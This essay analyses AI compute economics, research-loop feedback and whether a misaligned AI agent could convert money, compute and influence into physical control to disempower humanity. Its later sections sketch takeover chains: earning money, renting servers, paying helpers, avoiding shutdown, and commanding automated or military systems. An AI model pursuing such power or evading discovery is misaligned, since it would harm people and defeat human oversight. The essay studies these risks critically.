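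Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that, to fill the gap, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips into 2029, though Anthropic can withdraw from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. That is over $37 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026.

A company with plenty of cash can therefore be short of compute for more than a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An AI agent that acquired a fortune would also have to wait for compute, or outbid the companies already waiting.

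### More compute, better models

Scaling laws describe how a model improves as it is trained with more compute and data. The improvement is quite regular, but each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. Anson Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) made this easier to see by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the index each time its training compute is multiplied by *e* (about 2.7).

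A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 15 points, and a single point requires about 17% more compute. One more point costs about $17 million for a developer that spends $100 million on a training run, and about $1.7 billion for one that spends $10 billion. The conversion rate from compute to capability falls as compute grows, even though the curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart.

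Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so if efficiency triples, the same result takes a third of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Estimates for recent models differ a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues collect several by Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill, Hans Gundlach and their co-authors. Some cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and others cover all of training.

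| Estimate | Stage | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute cost of a $1 billion result three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times | $296 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), largest models | Pretraining | 2.5 times | $64 million |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | $37 million |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole process | 3.5 times | $23 million |
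| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10 times | $1 million |

(The last column assumes that the price of compute stays the same.)

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. But the two estimates for the whole process also differ nearly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 23 after three years. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement.

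Gundlach's two figures raise another problem. If new methods help large models more than small ones, some of the gain that looks algorithmic comes from scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute, and they might look for different methods if compute stopped growing.

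### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

A developer can also use compute when someone runs the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, and some systems try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A 2023 estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues convert to the Epoch scale, implies that an extra point of capability is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more compute at the time of use. The estimate predates the widespread use of reasoning models.

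AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The price per token can fall while the cost of completing a task rises. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to attempt a programming task, so the attempt costs $0.20. A new model costs $2 per million tokens, a fifth as much, but uses 200,000 tokens on the same task, so an attempt costs $0.40, twice as much as before.

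But the customer needs a working program, and some attempts fail. If the old model succeeds 25% of the time and the new one 80%, the average cost of a success falls from $0.80 to $0.50, assuming the customer can spot failures at no cost. If an engineer earning $100 an hour has to spend six minutes checking each attempt, each check adds $10 and the price of the tokens hardly matters. A success then costs $40.80 with the old model and $13 with the new one.

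Comparing prices for a fixed result avoids the confusion. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated cost of about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, nearly 390 times less. This is an unusually steep fall. OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing to get the first score, and developers then had another year to improve on a well-known test.

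In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain some of that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses their estimate for a test of graduate-level science questions. That estimate excludes hardware gains and covers only models with published weights. It shows the computing needed for the same score falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

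A price also includes the seller's margin. Tom's Hardware calculates that, after the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Prices alone would not have shown most of the fall in Anthropic's costs. The company passed on some later savings. It says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

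### What capability earns

Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models are one reason for the increase, but scarce compute probably helped too, because a company that can't serve every customer has little need to cut prices. Revenue per dollar of compute fell when more capacity arrived in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

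The $2.08 figure overstates what the whole loop returns because, besides compute, Anthropic pays staff and pays cloud companies for selling its models. The table divides Anthropic's revenue by all its operating costs.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per dollar of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $0.74 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | $1.09 |
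| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $0.97 |

By this measure the loop roughly breaks even. As in the loop test, a return above $1 would be a sign of production. But the measure understates the return for a fast-growing company, because much of what Anthropic spends on research in one quarter goes into models it will sell later. Dividing third-quarter revenue by second-quarter costs gives about $1.60, but this overstates the return because it leaves out the compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter to serve customers. The true return on a dollar probably lies between these two estimates, and it will depend on how long each model keeps selling before a better one replaces it.

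Developers' revenue is a poor measure of what their customers gain. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the developers' revenue. Businesses report much smaller gains. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

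These findings are compatible. A free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday benefits that person without adding to any firm's output. Finishing a task sooner may also leave an employee's firm with the same output if something else delays the work.

Software shows the second effect clearly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to want it. A company that sells coding tools may earn money from the extra coding activity, at least until its customers notice that releases have risen much less. Hindustan Times reports that companies have been watching their AI spending more closely and setting limits on their engineers.

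### Can researchers replace chips?

A shortage of chips for experiments can limit AI research. If AI systems take over the work of human researchers, a developer could have a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips. How much the extra labour would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

The elasticity of substitution measures how much a firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and the firm responds by using 20% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is near zero, the firm needs the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each taxi on the road.

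Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and labour increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort less than doubles, and would do so however much labour was added. With an elasticity of 1 it rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2 it rises about thirtyfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering wages, staff numbers, compute and its price. They used two models to estimate how compute per employee responded when compute became cheaper relative to labour.

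The first model treats compute itself as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

The second model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a full-size experiment needs 100 times as much of it, each experiment costs ten times more. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies didn't replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, having a hundred times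 as many researchers would add almost nothing to research progress without more experiments.

Whether AI research can speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on which model is right, and the data can't settle that. If the first model were well specified, adding the size of the largest AI models to it should not change its result, but it does. The second model, however, relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments, the quantity the second model is about, never changed.

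Even the figure for 2024 is in doubt. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took 90%. The two sources may define research differently. The same error in every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could affect it greatly.

Researchers can often learn from small experiments, which is a reason to doubt the near-zero estimate. A method that works on a model a thousandth of the size will often work on the full one, though Gundlach's results suggest that many important gains appear only at scale. I think this evidence is too uncertain to favour either number, and a direct test would be more useful than additional old payroll data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply,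 ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

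1. Research effort into algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into it, so they set this number at 1.
2. Algorithms into capability. They use the 6.5 index points from the scaling data, on the assumption that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute.
3. Capability into research effort. This is the least certain number, so they work out how large it would have to be.

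Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. The paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a model of the newer generation made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop would fade without more people or chips.

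Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is based on engineers' beliefs about their own work. A separate survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But Cunningham and colleagues also think each point is worth more now than it was a year ago, and an average over 16 points would not show that increase.

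The choice of estimate for algorithmic progress matters just as much. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research effort still triples, the first number rises from 1 to 2.1.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, but both of its numbers come from published estimates, so the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is fairly weak. Research effort may also have started growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress didn't speed up to match, the return on effort has fallen.

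Tadepalli objects to measuring AI progress with a single number, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do the work of the best AI researcher alive. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A system that can do every task but needs a whole data centre for each one does the work of very few researchers. If a system can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest, and their speed limits the pace of research no matter how little compute the system uses.

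Tadepalli therefore requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough, and scores each so that anything above 1 passes. Capability scores 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency scores 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The loop sustained itself in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published estimates. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and much of the data is old.

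More usefully, he found that efficiency had the lower score in 80% of the simulations. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains. His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, so even the 49% is too high if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right.

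### Buying a way round the bottleneck

All these calculations hold compute fixed, but a developer can use revenue from its models to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues say individual companies are clearly doing this already, and that this revenue loop could speed up progress even if the research loop were not enough on its own. They expect the revenue loop to be slower because chips and power stations take longer to build than software, and they have not yet quantified it.

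Investors can speed up this conversion by paying for compute before the revenue exists. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal, including $26 billion from companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, several of which also sell it chips or computing. The total is more than three times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The company was mostly converting an expectation of future capability into money.

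Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It can cancel some of these contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that it has to pay for the rest whether or not it uses the computing, while many of its customers can leave at any time. If a rival's model became clearly better, Anthropic's income could fall within weeks, but it would still be paying for the chips years later.

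## How much convertibility the AI risk argument needs

Anthropic buys compute as a legal company, with investors who give it cash long before its models earn any. The AI agent in the example from the opening section has an internet connection, a goal its makers did not intend and whatever it can get by selling its work. To conclude that such an agent could disempower humanity, one has to accept four premises:

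1. More of some all-purpose resource, such as money or compute, helps an agent achieve almost any goal.
2. A capable AI system could obtain at least one such resource.
3. It could turn that resource into the others on the scale needed to disempower humanity.
4. Frictions such as law, distrust, delay and detection would not stop it in time.

These premises cover only part of Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad sets out in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Carlsmith also claims that people will be able to build dangerously capable systems, will have strong incentives to do so, and will find safe systems much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. Convertibility has little bearing on those claims.

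### Resources that help with any goal

Tarsney represents an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For example, a stranded traveller with $20 might have a 50% chance of getting home tonight, while one with $200 might have a 95% chance. Tarsney then asks what we should expect an agent to choose if we know only that it has some final goals.

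If one situation widens an agent's options "in every direction" compared with another, the agent will almost certainly choose it, because it can then make its preferred outcome slightly more likely, whatever that outcome is. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or compute might widen options in this way, so agents with nearly any goal would seek them. But he says this involves quite a bit of idealisation, because most real choices close off some options while opening others. An agent that spends a year earning money can't spend that year on anything else, and one that buys 10,000 chips may attract unwanted attention.

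Tarsney proves that, for choices that involve trade-offs, no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to do. To see why, suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent must choose between two options, called here a veto and a boost. The veto lets it exclude one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

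| Agent | Value of A, B and C to it | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with A or B | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Wants only A | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is content with A or B can guarantee a satisfactory outcome by vetoing C. The agent that wants only A does better with the boost. A complete ranking must place the veto above, below or level with the boost, and each placement gives wrong predictions for some population of agents.

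An analyst who knows more about the agents' goals can better predict their choices. Let A be worth 1 to the agent, C worth 0, and B worth some amount m in between. The veto is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost 3/5 + m/5, so the agent prefers the veto whenever m is above 1/3. If every value of m is equally likely, it will choose the veto two times out of three. But this prediction depends on an assumption about what agents want, which a general measure of power was supposed to make unnecessary.

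Easy conversion would also solve the problem. If an agent could exchange a veto for a boost and back without losing anything, it could start with either and get whichever it preferred, so the two would give it equal power.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, and coming close is nearly as good. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and leaving things as they are at 0.9. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If leaving things as they are is worth only 0.05 to it, any chance above 5% is enough. (Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property is partly an attempt to raise that value.)

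Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where even the most powerful can't come close to total control. The case for expecting an AI system to attempt a takeover therefore depends partly on how well resources such as money can be converted into control. An agent that could turn money into control of nearly everything would have a much stronger reason to seek money than one that could only buy more servers.

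Having power also doesn't always require taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other.

### Why most people don't rob banks

Thorstad objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the risk argument has to show both that power would help AI systems achieve their goals and that many of them would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

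He doesn't think mathematical results have filled this gap. In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between the states of a simple environment and collect rewards. They proved, roughly, that if one state leaves more options open than another, most ways of shuffling the rewards make the first at least as good to be in as the second. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

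Thorstad responds by adding a region called Dreamland to the environment. Dreamland has many harmless states, such as counting sheep, and an agent that enters can never leave. The same reasoning implies that most agents would go there, because it has so many states. If so, developers have an easy way to keep AI systems from doing harm. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

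This is a strong objection to proofs that count options, but it matters less for money and compute. A firm with more chips can run more programs for any purpose, however anyone counts the possible states.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce systems that care so little about people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had been given that sole aim, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence of how a system would act, because a model may be able to explain why something is wrong and still give that little weight during a long task. The harmful options in such a task are also usually much less obviously wrong than giving everyone tumours.

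There is good reason to think that resources help with most goals, but much less reason to think that most AI systems would disempower humanity to get them. The second claim depends on what the systems value, which we can't infer from conversion rates between resources.

### Getting the first resource

A capable AI system already has knowledge in its weights. The best objection to the second premise is that the system may not hold any resource securely enough to use it against people's wishes. The account holder owns the system's earnings, and the cloud company can switch off its server. Other copies of the same model may also be selling the same skills, which would lower the price of its work.

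An AI system may not have to earn or steal resources if people give it control of theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that competition will push companies to let AI systems make more of their investment, hiring and supplier decisions. Suppose a manufacturer that spends $500 million a year lets an AI system choose what to buy and from whom. The system decides where the money goes without owning any of it. A freelance AI agent making $500 a month would need more than 80,000 years to earn what this system directs in one year.

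The manufacturer can take this authority back, but only if someone notices a problem, and it may hesitate if its staff no longer know how to do the work. At least some capable systems are therefore likely to control a substantial resource, even if few could keep it once their owners objected.

### One workable chain is enough

The five resources lose value when converted, some conversions run only one way, and large conversions are often harder than small ones. These limits don't refute the third premise, because an AI system needs only one chain of conversions that ends in enough control, not free movement among all five resources.

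Suppose an agent has $10 billion and loses 90% of the value at each of three conversions, ending up with $10 million worth of physical control. If that is enough for its plan, the plan can work even though the agent could never get its money back and no single number could rank all the bundles of resources it might have held along the way. If it needs $50 million worth of control, it must start with $50 billion. Losses raise the amount of money the agent needs, but no amount is enough if the rate at any of the three conversions is zero.

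The premise is therefore compatible with the weakest of the three theses about power, that it only partially orders bundles of resources, so some bundles can't be ranked against each other. The agent can convert its money into a factory even if nobody can say which is worth more.

A chain of conversions fails if any step fails. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the chain has about a 3% chance. Having several routes improves an agent's odds. With ten independent routes that each have a 3% chance, it has about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds.

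But routes are rarely independent. If all ten end with the same step, such as getting past a power station's guards, and the agent has a 10% chance of completing that step, then its overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, however many ways it has of reaching the guards. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but other routes and shared vulnerabilities still need examining.

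The steps in the running example differ a good deal in how well they scale.

| Conversion | On a small scale | On the scale of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge into money | The agent sells programming work | AI models earn billions a month, but for companies with staff, customers and contracts |
| Money into compute | It rents a server within an hour | Large buyers order a year or more ahead |
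| Compute into knowledge | It runs more copies of itself | A better successor needs far more chips, as well as data and experiments |
| Money and knowledge into influence | It pays a few helpers and persuades some other people | Most of the effect of persuasion fades within months, and trust takes years |
| Influence into physical control | A helper signs a lease on a warehouse | Power stations, chip factories and armies depend on thousands of people and on outside suppliers |

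Every step seems feasible on a small scale. Influence and physical control look hardest to expand because they require many people to keep cooperating. The other three steps become slower and more expensive at scale, but companies already complete them.

How hard the last step, gaining physical control, is for an agent depends on whether it has to build its own forces or can take over existing ones. American mobilisation in the Second World War took about three years, while Beanstalk's attacker needed only seconds because software carried out the vote. An AI system would therefore gain physical control much more easily if software already ran the factories and weapons.

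### Replacing people who might refuse

Many of the frictions in this chain come from people. A banker can ask who owns an account, an engineer can leave a captured factory, and a soldier can refuse to fire. Defenders of the fourth premise often reply to critics that AI will remove these frictions by doing these jobs.

If an AI system could do a star engineer's work, money would buy results more reliably. Anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of the system, and the copies wouldn't leave to join a competitor. At present, an investor who wants to build rockets has to find exceptional engineers, which is hard for someone who isn't an engineer. There are few of them, and some care more about a particular project than about pay. Jeff Bezos had billions of dollars and founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. SpaceX still became far more successful, though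 large government contracts also helped it.

If Blue Origin and SpaceX can both rent the same AI engineer, neither gains an advantage over the other. The advantage goes to whoever has what is still scarce, such as launch sites, electricity, chips and permits. Cheap AI labour therefore makes it easier to turn money into engineering without making it equally easy to turn money into control. It also helps defenders, because banks and police forces can use the same systems to look for suspicious accounts.

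AI could change the control of armed force more. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. A leader with AI soldiers might not face such a refusal. Human soldiers each decide whether to obey, but copies of one model may all decide the same way, so anyone who secretly trained the model to obey him would control the whole army.

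Developers could instead train military systems to refuse unlawful orders. Every copy might then refuse together, which would make a coup harder than it is today. Whether automation makes a coup easier therefore depends on who trains the systems and who can check the result. In either case, a leader who relied on AI soldiers would have to trust them, because if they had goals of their own, he would have given them much of what they needed to take over.

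Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control without a coup or any AI system seeking power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Pay for labour is about 60% of American national output, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so grow richer.

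People might have less and less say over what the economy does but remain comfortable. In a more severe case, they might be unable to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

This account doesn't depend on AI systems seeking resources, because competition gives firms and states a reason to acquire them. It also avoids many of the frictions in the running example, because the companies already have bank accounts, lawyers and a right to own data centres, and they don't need to hide. But it does require wealth to turn into political influence, and the evidence on American campaign money suggests that donors get access to politicians more reliably than they get votes.

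Limited political influence may still be enough for the AI risk argument. A company needs no new law to replace its workers with AI. It only has to block bills that would restrict the practice, and it is easier to use money to block a bill than to pass one. Wealth could therefore greatly speed up gradual disempowerment even if it converts poorly into control of the government.

Norway is a reason to doubt that a government stops serving its citizens once it has a source of income besides their taxes. Its government gets a large part of its revenue from oil and gas, but the country remains one of the world's most democratic. It was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth. But Norwegians still staff the government, the army and most of the economy, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if nobody needed them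 for anything.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing influence may use what they have left to interrupt that progress. Local opponents have already stopped data centres in the United States, and a government could tax AI companies more heavily or limit what they may automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist such measures, and competition between countries would put any country that acted alone at a disadvantage.

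Replacing human cooperation also requires human cooperation at first. Until robots can build and repair power stations, chip factories and other robots, people have to do it. An agent that wanted to stop depending on electricians would need electricians to install the machines that replaced them. It would need the most cooperation early on, when it had the fewest resources to obtain it. If companies and governments had already automated these jobs for their own reasons, the agent would need much less cooperation from the start.

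### How long the agent has

A friction can protect people just by slowing the agent down. Suppose an agent starts with $1 million, needs $10 billion, and can double its money every three months. It needs a little over 13 doublings, which take 40 months. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone discovers it and shuts it down, it has about a 13% chance of reaching its goal. If it could double its money every month, it would need just over 13 months and have about a 50% chance of reaching its goal.

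Starting with more money also helps. An agent that starts with $1 billion and doubles its money every three months reaches $10 billion in ten months, with about a 60% chance of avoiding discovery. These figures are only illustrative, since the chance of discovery would probably rise as the agent's purchases grew. But they show why an agent that controls a large budget is more dangerous than an equally capable one that has to build up a fortune unnoticed.

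The agent in the running example starts with almost nothing. It could probably earn some money, rent some chips and get into a few buildings through paid helpers or a front company. But it looks very unlikely to gain control of enough power stations, factories and weapons to hold off governments, as long as those facilities and weapons depend on large numbers of people who have no reason to obey it.

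That judgement depends on the agent being only moderately more capable than the people it deals with. An agent far better than any human team at hacking might seize automated sites directly, without first acquiring money. One that could design new weapons might need much less physical control than an army does. Evidence about companies, donors and governments is only a limited guide to what such a system could do, because none of them had abilities like these.

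The same AI system would also be much more dangerous if a government had already put it in charge of part of its armed forces. It would have physical control from the start, without needing to buy influence to get it. Its main obstacles would be the people who could notice what it was doing, switch it off and run the equipment themselves. If those people had retired and nobody had trained replacements, the government might no longer be able to turn the system off safely.
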